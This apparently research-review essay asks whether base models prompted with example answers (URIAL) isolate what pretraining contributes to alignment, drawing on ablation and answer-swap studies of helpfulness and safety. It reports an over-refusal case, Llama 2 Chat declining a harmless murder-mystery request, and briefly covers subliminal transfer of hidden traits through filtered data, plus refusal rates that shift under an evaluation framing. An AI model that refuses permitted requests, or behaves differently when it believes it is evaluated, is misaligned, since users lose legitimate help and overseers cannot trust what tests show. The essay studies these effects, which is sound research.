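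According to the Anthropic paper, ordinary fine-tuning on the fourteen conversations would raise the probability the model assigns to similar text in general, whereas prompting with them makes the model predict what would follow them. Context distillation trains the model's weights to reproduce these prompted predictions without the prompt.

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, extended the method to detailed instructions and worked examples. When they distilled examples of turning questions into database queries, the model did 9% better than one trained on the examples directly. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) applies a version of the method to system prompts about medicine and safety, with only 50 training steps.

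Some evidence also comes from measurements inside the model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) gave tuned models a system prompt such as "You love cats" and measured the average change in their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Adding that average change to the activations, without the prompt, largely reproduced the prompt's effect. Training a second copy of the model on the prompted model's output produced a similar change, and reversing that change in the trained copy removed more than half of the new behaviour. These were simple prompts about a single preference, so a page of varied example answers may not work as simply.

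If a developer can move the effect of a prompt into the weights, then a change in the weights is a poor test of whether post-training has had an influence. Suppose a company distils URIAL into a base model. Most people would call the result a tuned model, but it would behave much like the base model with URIAL in its prompt, and the published comparisons count that prompted model as pretraining alone.

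An advocate of the superficial alignment hypothesis could use this to argue that if a page of text can do everything post-training does, then post-training is superficial. That is a reasonable claim about how much has to change, but it leaves open who decided what the page should contain.

### Traits that no reader could see

Subliminal learning raises the possibility that examples also pass on traits that even a reader who knows what to look for could not see in them. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025). The researchers instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and threw out any response that contained anything other than numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers, without the instruction, and the student often came to prefer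 owls.

Researchers have reproduced the effect, but it is erratic. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the central result but reports that one model, Ministral, does not show it. In an experiment by Feng and colleagues, a student model trained on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time when training adjusted only a very small set of added weights, and 3% of the time when it adjusted all the model's weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the preference largely disappeared when the system prompt in testing differed from the one in training. One student named the wolf in 50% of answers with the system prompt used in training and 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training.

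Transfer also depends on whether the teacher and student started as the same model. Cloud and colleagues argued that transfer through numbers requires a shared base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found exceptions using small base models without post-training. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of the students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median gain was 35 percentage points. When one was a Pythia and the other an OLMo, which has a different design, only 14% did, with a median gain of 2.5 points. Blank and colleagues attribute weak transfer to differences in how models represent the same idea internally, so the traces it leaves in one model's numbers have little effect on another model.

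Ordinary prose may carry a teacher model's traits to a different model more easily than numbers do. Feng and colleagues describe a variant in which the teacher answers instructions from Alpaca, with every detectable reference to its preference filtered out, and students with a different base model still pick up the preference. But later researchers found subtle hints of the preference in those answers, which people could often spot by reading, so part of this transfer is not really hidden. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports a case closer to example answers. Researchers told a Qwen model that it was GPT and removed all mention of the name from its output. A Gemma model trained on 100,000 of the resulting examples then ranked GPT first when asked which model it was.

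In most published in-context alignment prompts, the answers come from or imitate OpenAI's assistants, while the base model is a Llama or a Mistral. Hidden transfer through such answers should therefore be weak, if it occurs at all. It would be most likely in the prompts where Lake and colleagues used answers from Llama 2 Chat or Mistral Instruct, since these assistants can be tuned versions of the base model being prompted.

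All these experiments changed the student's weights, and the same text might do nothing in a prompt. The closest evidence about prompts comes from *It's Owl in the Numbers*, in which Zur, Loftus and colleagues told a tuned Qwen model that it loved the number 23. Its probability of naming the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%, so an apparently meaningless cue can work without training. But they gave an instruction rather than an example answer, and they had searched for numbers with this effect. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) reversed models' answers by combining many irrelevant details of wording, whose effects roughly added up in log odds. They had also searched for the details that worked.

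An assistant that answers three questions is not searching for anything, and the inference formula suggests that a hidden trait would then be hard to pass on. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) note that subliminal learning from a prompted teacher is a form of context distillation. They show that, in theory, no other system prompt fits the teacher's output as well as the one that produced it. In practice, their method recovered a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, each using 10,000 samples, so the output does contain evidence of the trait, but it is spread thinly across the samples.

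Suppose a hidden trait makes each token more likely by a thousandth of a bit on average (an invented figure; one bit doubles the odds). A training set of 10,000 sequences with 20 tokens each would provide 200 bits of evidence, which is overwhelming. A prompt of 1,000 tokens would provide one bit, improving prior odds of 1 to 100 to only 1 to 50.

### How much fits into a thousand tokens?

The length of a prompt also limits how much it can convey of any kind, hidden or visible. If a model has a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vⁿ possible prompts of n tokens, and picking one of them conveys at most

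n × log₂ V bits.

The Pythia models that Tang and colleagues used have a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, so each token can carry at most about 15.6 bits. A prompt as long as URIAL, which has 1,011 tokens, can therefore carry at most about 15,800 bits, just under 2 kilobytes.

This calculation assumes that every token is equally likely and independent of the others, which is far from true of English. If a model could predict the text well enough that each token carried only 3 bits on average, the same prompt would hold about 380 bytes. The figure is a limit on what post-training contributes to a prompted control only if the base model did not learn from assistants' answers during pretraining and the researchers use the same prompt for every test question.

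URIAL's two kilobytes is much less than the 151 kilobytes that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found enough for strong performance on some tasks. A prompt that short could not convey a large body of new facts or a new skill that takes a long description.

Choosing which writer to imitate takes far less information. In the worked example, the three answers multiplied the odds on a refusing assistant by 2,000, which is about 11 bits of evidence. Deciding whether to refuse a particular request takes a single bit. The limit is therefore a good reason to credit pretraining with a prompted model's knowledge, but almost no reason to credit it with the model's manners, refusals or choice of persona.

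The limit is also much looser for studies that change the examples with each question. By the same calculation, each of Han's prompts could hold nearly 6 kilobytes, and his whole pool of ChatGPT answers up to about 9.5 megabytes. A base model given different examples from that pool for each question has access to much more of ChatGPT's behaviour than three fixed answers could record.

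## How much of the result depends on the example answers?

Example answers, whoever wrote them, can't explain what a base model does without them. Several experiments have therefore removed the answers from the prompt or scrambled them. The results give a rough upper limit on how much post-training could have affected the comparison through the examples. That limit is fairly low for helpfulness in some tests, and high for refusing harmful requests.

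Let S(assistant) be the base model's score with answers written or styled by an assistant, S(free) its score with assistant-free answers, and S(none) its score with no examples. The effect of authorship is the difference between the first two, and

S(assistant) − S(free) ≤ S(assistant) − S(none), provided that S(free) ≥ S(none).

Removing the examples gives the right-hand side. The proviso matters because bad examples can make a base model perform worse than it would with no examples, as the scrambling experiments show.

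### Helpfulness and safety in URIAL's results

Lin and colleagues tried several prompts on the Llama-2-7b base model and compared its answers with those of Llama-2-7b-chat. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of answers to 800 ordinary requests, and ChatGPT rated the safety of answers to 200 harmful ones, both on a scale from 1 to 5. Even the prompt with no examples had headings marking the question and the place for an answer, so it gave the base model some help.

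The retrieved examples close about 89% of the gap on helpfulness [(3.98 − 3.05) ÷ (4.10 − 3.05)] and about 17% on safety [(2.17 − 1.57) ÷ (5.00 − 1.57)].

| Llama-2-7b with | Helpfulness | Share of gap closed | Safety | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.05 | 0% | 1.57 | 0% |
| Plain examples | 3.32 | 26% | 1.97 | 12% |
| Retrieved examples | 3.98 | 89% | 2.17 | 17% |
| URIAL, three examples | 4.22 | 111% | 4.29 | 79% |
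| URIAL, eight examples | 4.08 | 98% | 4.97 | 99% |
| No prompt, but tuned (Llama-2-7b-chat) | 4.10 | 100% | 5.00 | 100% |

The retrieved examples came largely from assistant-written data. They made the base model almost as helpful as the tuned one but left it nearly as unsafe as before, so using answers written by an assistant was not enough to make it safe. The likely reason is that few of the retrieved answers were refusals. A search for requests similar to a harmful one can only find answers that are already in the pool, and if those answers comply, the base model will tend to comply too.

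URIAL's three examples include a refusal, and its safety score is far higher than that of the retrieved examples. The eight-example version adds a second safety example and nearly closes the gap, with a small loss of helpfulness. But URIAL also has rules and a uniform style, which the retrieved examples lack, so this table can't show whether the refusal, the rules or the style made the base model safer.

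A share above 100% is a reason not to read these figures as a division of credit. URIAL beat the tuned model on helpfulness, perhaps partly because tuning had made Llama 2 Chat too cautious. When Lin and colleagues asked the 70-billion-parameter chat model for a good twist in a murder mystery, it refused and suggested a scavenger hunt instead. The base model of the same size offered ten twists when prompted with URIAL. The helpfulness gap is also only 1.05 points, so an error of 0.1 points in one prompted score changes the share by about ten percentage points.

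The contrast between helpfulness and safety is easier to see in the scores without examples. On a scale that starts at 1, Llama-2-7b scored 3.05 for helpfulness and 1.57 for safety, while the tuned model scored 4.10 and 5.00. Measured from the bottom of the scale, the base model had about two thirds of the tuned model's helpfulness and a seventh of its safety. The 70-billion-parameter base model was more helpful without examples, at 3.70, but no safer, at 1.50. A larger base model evidently has more knowledge and gives better explanations, but there is no particular reason for that to make it refuse harmful requests.

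Another result from Lin and colleagues makes it harder to attribute a model's refusals to the example refusal in its prompt. They gave the 70-billion-parameter base model URIAL's rules and only one example, a harmless one about renewable energy. Its safety score rose from 1.50 to 4.88, against 5.00 for the tuned model, even though the prompt contained no example of a refusal. Either the rules were enough, or the polite example answer led the model to imitate a writer who would also refuse harmful requests.

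### Rules as a second route

To distinguish between these possibilities, Huang and colleagues divided URIAL's prompt into three parts: the format (the marks that separate questions from answers), the rules and the examples. They tested all eight combinations on Llama 2 base models of three sizes, using 100 ordinary and 100 harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. These are the main results for the smallest and largest models.

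| In the prompt, besides the question | 7B helpfulness | 7B safety | 70B helpfulness | 70B safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.61 | 2.12 | 1.89 | 2.16 |
| Format | 2.68 | 1.47 | 3.11 | 1.74 |
| Format and rules | 3.34 | 3.19 | 3.80 | 4.43 |
| Format and examples | 4.29 | 4.75 | 4.88 | 4.97 |
| Format, rules and examples | 4.05 | 4.97 | 4.93 | 5.00 |

Adding only a paragraph of rules to the format raised the largest model's safety score from 1.74 to 4.43. Huang and colleagues' tuned Llama 2 Chat models all scored 4.97 or 5.00, so the rules closed about 83% of the gap to the tuned models. They closed about 63% of it for the 13-billion-parameter model and 49% for the smallest.

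Lin and colleagues adapted the rules from Llama-2-chat's system prompt, so the rules are a second way post-training can affect the prompted control. Replacing the example answers with ones written without an assistant, while keeping those rules, would leave most of the safety effect in place, at least in a large model.

The rules belong in the same class as the examples because, like an example refusal, they specify which tendency the model should display. One could reasonably object that anyone could write "do not give harmful answers" without an assistant to copy, and that a base model that obeys must have learned to do so in pretraining. But this objection again concerns the model's ability, not which tendency it displays.

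The examples also work without the rules. With only the format and examples, the largest model scored 4.97 on safety. Removing the rules from the full prompt thus lowers the score by 0.03 points and removing the examples lowers it by 0.57, but removing both lowers it by 3.26. Each part can largely make up for the absence of the other. A clean control therefore has to replace both, because removing one at a time hides how much they matter.

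Some of the other combinations show how hard it is to choose a baseline. The base models scored higher on safety when given only the question than when the format was added. This is probably because a model that rambles or repeats the question does no harm, whereas the format gets it to answer. The safety score counts both these failures and refusals as safe, so part of the apparent safety of an unprompted base model comes from its inability to answer properly.

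Removing a part can also break a prompt for reasons unrelated to what the part contained. A prompt with the rules but no format or examples worked with the two smaller models, but the 70-billion-parameter model kept repeating the prompt's pattern instead of responding to 161 of the 200 requests. Its helpfulness score was 1.79, lower than with no prompt.

### What kind of help do the examples add?

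Huang and colleagues also rated separate aspects of helpfulness, and depth and engagement depended more on the examples than clarity and factual accuracy did. With the format alone, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 4.27 for clarity and 4.03 for factual accuracy, but 2.09 for depth and 2.63 for engagement. The full prompt raised clarity and accuracy by about 0.7 points each, and depth and engagement by more than 2.2. Average answer length rose from 94 words to 175.

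Adding the rules to the format left the average length at 94 words and raised depth only to 2.66. The longer and warmer answers came mainly from the examples, as expected given what URIAL's designers put into them. Without examples, a base model gives a shorter, flatter answer that is usually clear and mostly right.

Example answers can make a base model less accurate on plain questions of fact. Huang and colleagues used 3,610 questions from Natural Questions and checked whether the first sentence of each response contained the right answer. The largest base model scored 42.2 with no prompt, 34.3 with URIAL and 29.4 after tuning. The order was the same at the two smaller sizes. The scoring favours base models because it ignores any nonsense after the first sentence, but the result still makes it very unlikely that the model's factual knowledge came from the example answers.

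The examples also did not pass on some of what post-training does. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. The largest base model averaged 30.9% with no prompt, 31.1% with URIAL and 45.5% after tuning, so URIAL closed about 1% of the gap. The two smaller base models did worse with URIAL than without it. URIAL did not carry over the precision of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in following instructions, but its examples contain no instructions that a program can check, and examples chosen for the purpose might do better.

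### Scrambling the answers

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* reports finer experiments that kept some parts of URIAL's examples and changed others. The researchers tested two newer base models, Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Llama-3.1-8B, on the first question of each MT-Bench conversation, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. Their version of URIAL has no refusal or safety rules, and its example answers are about renewable energy, an arithmetic problem and deep frying a turkey, so the experiments concern only helpfulness.

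| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Each answer moved to the wrong question | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Answers to other questions of the same type | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Answers to questions of a different type | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Questions with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

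The tuned versions of the two models scored 8.06 and 8.27, so URIAL closed only 31% of the gap for Mistral and 35% for Llama. If example answers written without an assistant's influence would do at least as well as no examples, then having an assistant's imitators write them should add at most about half a point for Mistral and 0.7 for Llama on this test.

The prompt with answers but no questions isolates the effect of the answers. It produced 89% of URIAL's improvement for Mistral and 83% for Llama. The remaining difference for Mistral, 0.05 points, is smaller than the 0.09-point difference between two Mistral runs with no examples, which scored 6.52 and 6.61.

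The opposite condition includes only the questions, which supply topics and a format but no sample answer. On balance, the questions made the results worse, perhaps because the base models continued them as a list. Using the questions alone as a neutral control is therefore risky.

When each example answer was moved to the wrong question, both base models did worse than with no examples. The prompt still contained every word of the original examples, so if the models were picking up only an assistant's vocabulary and layout, they should have benefited almost as much as from correctly matched examples. They apparently also picked up the relation between question and answer, and in this prompt the answers have nothing to do with the questions.

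An unsuitable form in the example answers hurt the base models' scores much more than wrong content did. When a coding question was paired with a random answer to another coding question, the scores stayed close to those with no examples, but they fell by more than two points when the random answer was of a different type altogether.

These effects grew with the number of examples. The researchers repeated the experiment with six examples, adding three written by GPT-4-Turbo and selected for their high scores. Intact examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's score to 7.81, while pairing the answers with the wrong questions lowered it to 2.13. Answers without questions now gave only about half of the improvement. With a longer prompt, a base model evidently learns more from how questions and answers are paired and relies less on the style of the answers alone.

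The results show that the answers provide most of URIAL's small benefit on this test. It is unclear whether any well-written answers would have done the same, because every condition with answers used text written by an assistant or by people imitating one.

The same researchers measured where in a response the prompt has its effect. They ran Mistral-7B-v0.2 on 25 answers by GPT-4-Turbo, once with URIAL in the prompt and once without, and compared its probabilities for each next token. The probabilities differed substantially for the first few tokens, then the difference fell almost to zero. Lin and colleagues had found a similar pattern between base and tuned models.

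### How helpful is a base model without examples?

Mistral scored 6.52 without examples, which is surprisingly high for a model with no training as an assistant. The score depends on the decoding settings, which the researchers took from URIAL. They set the temperature, which controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable next token, to zero, and used a repetition penalty to make tokens the model had already used less likely. These settings stop a base model from drifting off topic or repeating itself. Other settings lowered the base model's score considerably but made little difference to the tuned model, so one effect of tuning is to make good answers likely even when tokens are chosen more randomly.

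Older base models do much worse without a prompt. In Huang and colleagues' tests on the same benchmark, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model's first-question score was 4.05 when given only the question, 6.34 with URIAL and 6.65 after tuning. URIAL closed 88% of the gap between the first and last scores, compared with 31% for Mistral. Both the models and the test conditions differ, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from better pretraining.

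Base models without examples look worse on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model judge compares their responses to 805 requests with GPT-4-Turbo's. After an adjustment for length, Mistral-7B-v0.2 won only 2.9% of comparisons with no examples and 12.0% with one. Llama-3.1-8B went from 3.0% to 8.7%. GPT-4-Turbo also wrote the examples, so the base models were imitating the model they were compared with. A direct comparison probably penalizes a plain answer more than a separate rating does. Base models can clearly answer many questions without examples, but they aren't helpful on every measure.

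The benefit depends closely on what the examples contain, as scores on the second question in each MT-Bench conversation show. With the original URIAL prompt, whose examples all stop after one answer, Llama-3.1-8B scored 5.31 on these follow-up questions, barely above its 5.17 with no prompt. After the researchers had GPT-4o add a second question and answer to the examples, the model's score rose to 6.44, and the share of the gap closed rose from 5% to 50%.

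### Newer base models

More recent base models vary greatly by family in how much prompting they need. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tests whether base models answer questions with and without a template, which is short text that marks the user's question and the assistant's turn to reply. Qwen2.5 models did best without a template, answering 100% of the questions. Llama and DeepSeek models improved with a suitable template, and DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often without one.

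*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) makes a similar comparison by inspecting responses rather than scoring them. Qwen3 base models broke tasks down into coherent numbered lists and kept a consistent persona, while Llama-3 base models often repeated generic definitions or echoed the prompt. Numbered lists and a consistent persona are among the things URIAL's examples are meant to supply, so a Qwen base model may lose much less of the assistant style than Llama 2 did when the examples are removed.

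Refusals still change a good deal after post-training. In a pilot experiment, *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared OLMo-3-7B base with its tuned version on the same prompts, so neither had example answers that the other lacked. The tuned model refused more often than the base model, by 34 percentage points when the prompt described the request as part of an internal safety evaluation, 19 points when it described ordinary deployment, and 22 points when it gave neither description. Harmful compliance was 13 to 23 points lower in the tuned model.

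The description of the situation affected the two models in opposite ways. The base model refused about 11 points less often under the evaluation description than under the deployment one, whereas post-training increased refusals most under the evaluation description. A change of context alone can therefore shift a base model's refusal rate by about ten points, without any examples of how an assistant refuses.

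## What changes when a different writer answers the same questions?

Removing the example answers from a prompt takes away their facts, length, layout and manner all at once. Keeping the questions and having someone else answer them tests the effect of authorship more directly. Two studies did this with URIAL, whose answers imitate an assistant's, by replacing them with answers from a tuned assistant. The change had a small or moderate effect on helpfulness. In smaller models, it had a large effect on refusing harmful requests. Unexpectedly, these models were safer with URIAL's original answers than with the tuned assistant's.

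### GPT-4's answers to URIAL's questions

Huang and colleagues used a version of URIAL whose three example questions are about renewable energy, torturing a friend who stole money, and deep frying a turkey. They replaced URIAL's answers with GPT-4's answers to the same questions and kept the rules and format the same. Then they ran their usual safety test of 100 harmful requests on the Llama 2 base models. They also tested a version that added the sentence "However, I cannot assist with that request." to GPT-4's reply about torture.

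| Example answers, with URIAL's rules and format | 7B safety | 13B safety | 70B safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.19 | 3.78 | 4.43 |
| URIAL's | 4.97 | 4.95 | 5.00 |
| GPT-4's | 3.50 | 3.84 | 4.92 |
| GPT-4's, with the added sentence | 3.88 | 4.36 | 4.93 |

The damage was uneven, which the averages don't show. With URIAL's answers in the prompt, 99 of the smallest model's 100 responses got the top safety score. With GPT-4's answers, 58 did and 32 got the lowest score, compared with 21 lowest scores for the 13-billion-parameter model and none for the largest model.

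For the two smaller models, GPT-4's answers were barely better than no examples. They added 0.31 points to the smallest model's score and 0.06 to the next one's, while URIAL's answers added 1.78 and 1.17. Most of the remaining safety seems to have come from the rules.

A researcher might measure how much pretraining supplies, as opposed to post-training, by the share of the gap between a base model and its tuned version that a prompt closes. That share can depend heavily on who wrote the example answers. With only the format in its prompt, the smallest base model scored 1.47 for safety, and its tuned version scored 5.00. URIAL's answers and rules closed 99% of that gap, while GPT-4's answers with the same rules closed 58%.

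The result held when Huang and colleagues repeated the swap with a second format and with Llama-2-chat's system prompt in place of URIAL's rules, making four combinations in all. The smallest model lost between 1.47 and 2.02 points, the middle one lost between 1.01 and 1.14, and the largest never lost more than 0.08.

### A softer refusal from the assistant

The two answers about torture begin almost identically, with "sorry" in the first or second sentence and "However" straight after it. URIAL's answer then explicitly refuses to help. GPT-4's says that revenge isn't a healthy way to address the situation, and the rest of its three paragraphs cover talking to the friend, finding a mediator and deciding whether the friendship is worth keeping. GPT-4's answer is safe because it gives no help with torture, but it contains no explicit refusal and is about twice as long as URIAL's.

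A base model could reasonably continue GPT-4's answers as if they were written by someone who gives long, considerate advice to anyone who asks. Such advice is weak evidence that the writer would refuse harmful requests. The response lengths fit this reading. On harmful requests, the smallest model wrote an average of 95 words with URIAL's answers in the prompt and 282 with GPT-4's.

Huang and colleagues suspected the missing sentence, which is why they added it. It recovered 26% of the smallest model's loss and 47% of the 13-billion-parameter model's:

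(3.88 − 3.50) ÷ (4.97 − 3.50) ≈ 0.26 and (4.36 − 3.84) ÷ (4.95 − 3.84) ≈ 0.47

One seven-word sentence therefore probably explains a good part of the difference, though not most of it in either model. The number of responses with the lowest score fell from 32 to 23 in the smallest model and from 21 to 11 in the next. With 100 requests, chance could explain a drop of nine, but it is less likely to explain similar drops in two models. Some of the remaining difference may come from the advice that still followed the sentence, or from GPT-4's other two answers, which also changed and nobody tested separately.

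The largest model did almost as well without the sentence. It may have recognised GPT-4's advice as a refusal, or relied more on the rules, which had raised its score to 4.43 without any examples. Huang and colleagues did not test GPT-4's answers without the rules, which would have helped separate these explanations.

URIAL's designers refused more plainly than GPT-4 did when answering the same question about a stolen sum of money. They had deliberately put words typical of tuned assistants, such as "cannot", in their examples, while GPT-4 didn't use that word in this answer. People who have studied an assistant can, when imitating it, use its typical words more often than it does.

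Lake and colleagues reprint Llama 2 Chat's answer to the same question, which is a more explicit refusal than GPT-4's. The answer opens by saying that the model cannot provide advice on how to harm or torture someone. URIAL's refusal is closer to Llama 2 Chat's than to GPT-4's. Knowing that a tuned assistant wrote an answer is therefore little help in predicting how explicit a refusal will be. The prompt also contains only one GPT-4 answer to each question, and GPT-4 might have refused more plainly if asked again.

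Authorship is therefore a poor guide to what an example answer contains. In these small models, people's imitations of an assistant affected refusals more than an assistant's own answers did, although one might expect the assistant's answers to bring more post-training into the prompt. Replacing GPT-4's answers with URIAL's to get a cleaner control would have made the problem worse.

On 100 ordinary requests, the same swap barely changed helpfulness. The score fell by 0.07 points for the smallest model, rose by 0.06 for the 13-billion-parameter model and fell by 0.03 for the largest. The two larger models gained slightly in depth. The smallest model's answers grew from an average of 212 words to 406 across all 200 requests, and their clarity score dropped from 4.36 to 4.07.

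### The tuned model's own answers

Lake and colleagues tested how closely a base model could imitate a particular assistant. The base models were Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters, and the assistants were Llama 2 Chat and Mistral Instruct. The Mistral models are not an exact pair, since the base model is version 0.1 and the tuned one is version 0.2. The test used 434 short, controversial questions, such as whether the gender wage gap is a myth, and 50 open-ended ones, such as why parrots can talk.

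They began with the original URIAL prompt and replaced its three answers with the tuned model's answers to the same questions. In other prompts they also changed the questions, using three picked at random from the test set or the three most similar to the question being asked, always with the tuned model's answers. In another version they chose the three questions whose answers were most similar to the tuned model's answer to the test question, which requires having that answer in advance.

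To compare two responses, they removed common words such as "the", reduced the rest to their stems so that "refuse" and "refusing" count as one, and calculated the Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = (number of stems in both responses) ÷ (number of stems in either response)

If two responses each have 100 distinct stems and share 50 of them, their similarity is 50 ÷ 150, or 0.33. For every question, Lake and colleagues compared each of five responses from the base model with a response from the tuned model. The table shows the average similarities. Its last row compares different responses by the tuned model to the same question.

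| Prompt | Llama 2, controversial | Llama 2, open-ended | Mistral, controversial | Mistral, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| URIAL's questions and answers | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| URIAL's questions, tuned model's answers | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Random questions, tuned model's answers | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Similar questions, tuned model's answers | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
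| Tuned model compared with itself | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

Changing the writer while keeping the questions raised the similarity by 0.02 to 0.04 across both models and both sets of questions. This is small compared with the effect of adding URIAL's examples, which was 0.16 and 0.11 for Llama 2. Choosing similar questions was no better than choosing random ones, even when the selection used the tuned model's answer.

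Little of this increase is specific to the assistant that wrote the answers. Lake and colleagues also compared each base model's responses with those of the other family's assistant. When Mistral Instruct's answers replaced URIAL's in the prompt, the Mistral base model's similarity to Mistral Instruct rose by 0.02 on controversial questions and 0.03 on open-ended ones. Its similarity to Llama 2 Chat, which wrote none of the answers in the prompt, rose by 0.03 on both. For the Llama 2 base model, similarity to the assistant that wrote the answers rose about twice as much as similarity to the other one, though the differences are close to rounding error.

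Length probably explains part of the increase. On controversial questions, Llama 2 with no examples averaged 37 words per response, and a response that short cannot share much of the vocabulary of a 412-word one. The Llama 2 base model's average rose from 203 words with URIAL's example answers to 272 with Llama 2 Chat's.

The example answers show where the extra length came from. URIAL lists five sources of renewable energy, and Llama 2 Chat lists ten. URIAL gives the detective six ways to get a confession, while Llama 2 Chat gives ten after a preamble that begins, "As a responsible AI language model, I must remind you". URIAL's designers wrote no such line for their assistant, which shows that people imitating an assistant can leave out its habits as well as exaggerate them.

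GPT-4 also rated the quality of the Llama 2 responses, and here the change of writer looks more important. Average helpfulness was as follows.

| Llama 2 (7B) | Controversial | Share of gap closed | Open-ended | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 2.21 | 0% | 3.08 | 0% |
| URIAL's answers | 4.00 | 70% | 4.34 | 68% |
| Llama 2 Chat's answers, URIAL's questions | 4.29 | 81% | 4.56 | 80% |
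| Llama 2 Chat's answers, similar questions | 4.41 | 86% | 4.74 | 89% |
| Tuned (Llama 2 Chat) | 4.78 | 100% | 4.94 | 100% |

Replacing only the answers increased the share of the gap closed by about 11 or 12 percentage points. The weights, questions and rules were identical, so none of that increase can reflect a difference in what Llama 2 learned in pretraining. The increase measures the problem with this kind of control in one case, although it compares answers from a tuned assistant with answers from people imitating one. These prompts cannot show how much of the first 70% also depends on an assistant's influence.

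Depth improved most, by about 0.6 points on both sets of questions. Engagement rose slightly on open-ended questions but fell from 3.79 to 3.50 on controversial ones, perhaps because URIAL's writers had worked hard on a warm tone.

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, a tuned assistant's answers did not make the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model more helpful. The two studies used different assistants, test questions, versions of URIAL and judges, so it is unclear why their results differ. It may matter that Lake and colleagues' examples came from the tuned version of the model being prompted, but the similarity scores give little support to that idea. There is reason to be wary of any general figure for how much more helpful a model becomes when an assistant writes the examples.

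### What the summaries give away

Lake and colleagues report that a base model can produce responses as similar to a tuned model's as the tuned model's are to each other when its prompt includes GPT-4's summaries of the tuned model's answers. For each of URIAL's questions, the prompt gave the question, the summary and then the answer. It ended with the test question and a summary of the tuned model's answer to that question.

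These summaries are detailed. The one for renewable energy lists all ten of Llama 2 Chat's items in the same order: solar, wind, hydroelectric, geothermal and biomass energy, hydrogen fuel cells, tidal and wave power, biofuels and green gas. The one for the detective covers nearly all the recommended techniques. Such a summary already specifies what to include, which side of a controversy to take and how many points to make, so a base model only has to expand it in the manner of the examples. Because the similarity measure counts shared words, every word the model copies from the summary is also likely to raise its score.

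With summaries, average similarity rose to 0.25 and 0.28 for Llama 2 and to 0.29 and 0.31 for Mistral. The last figure is higher than the 0.29 that Mistral Instruct scored when compared with itself on the open-ended questions, so the base model's response was, on average, closer to a particular Mistral Instruct answer than another Mistral Instruct answer would be. The summary most likely revealed what that particular answer said, since general knowledge of how an assistant writes could hardly produce such a close match.

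The other three averages are still below the tuned model's similarity to itself. Lake and colleagues base their claim on a different figure, the best of the base model's five responses, which they compare with the tuned model's average. This maximum reached 0.31 and 0.33 for Llama 2 and 0.35 on both sets for Mistral. They chose it because they wanted to know whether some of a base model's responses come close to the tuned model's, and they expected its responses to vary more. The maximum is reasonable for that purpose, but it gives the base model five attempts to reach a similarity that the tuned model has to reach on average, so it is weaker evidence of how the base model usually behaves.

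To check the word counts, Lake and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate 30 Llama 2 responses from each set of questions, giving 0 for little match with the tuned model, 1 for matching content and 2 for matching content and format. With summaries in the prompt, the responses averaged 1.40 on controversial questions and 1.73 on open-ended ones. This is good evidence that a 7-billion-parameter base model can write a convincing assistant's answer from an outline. Lake and colleagues count anything a prompt can reliably evoke as already present in the model, and by that standard the experiment succeeds. But this prompt is the weakest of theirs as a control for post-training, because one tuned assistant wrote the example answers and chose the content of the response, and another condensed that content into notes.

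### Examples from different collections

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* compares URIAL with examples from two fine-tuning data sets. The researchers prompted Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Llama-3.1-8B with random examples from either Instruct-SkillMix, which GPT-4-Turbo wrote, or Evol-Instruct, and scored the responses on MT-Bench.

Three examples from Instruct-SkillMix did as well as URIAL's three on Mistral and better on Llama, judged by the score on the first question in each conversation. Three from Evol-Instruct did worse than URIAL's on both models. Evol-Instruct examples also did worse than Instruct-SkillMix examples at every number of examples tested, and also when the researchers used the two sets for fine-tuning.

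Evol-Instruct has 70,000 examples, so its unnamed writer was probably a tuned assistant too. If so, the difference is between two sources written by assistants. The researchers attribute the difference to quality. Instruct-SkillMix's answers are certainly elaborate. One gives a person planning a digital literacy course for older people seven numbered sections, with suggestions for software, quizzes and monthly follow-up sessions.

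Quality could plausibly explain the higher scores, but so could bias in the judge. GPT-4 scored the responses, and GPT-4-Turbo wrote the Instruct-SkillMix examples that the base models imitated. If GPT-4 favours the style of related models, it would give the responses based on those examples higher scores even if a human reader found both sets equally useful. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because no person rated the responses.

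Selecting examples can also make up the difference between the collections. The researchers searched Evol-Instruct for the examples that most improved Mistral's score when added to URIAL, as they had done with Instruct-SkillMix. URIAL alone scored about 7.0.

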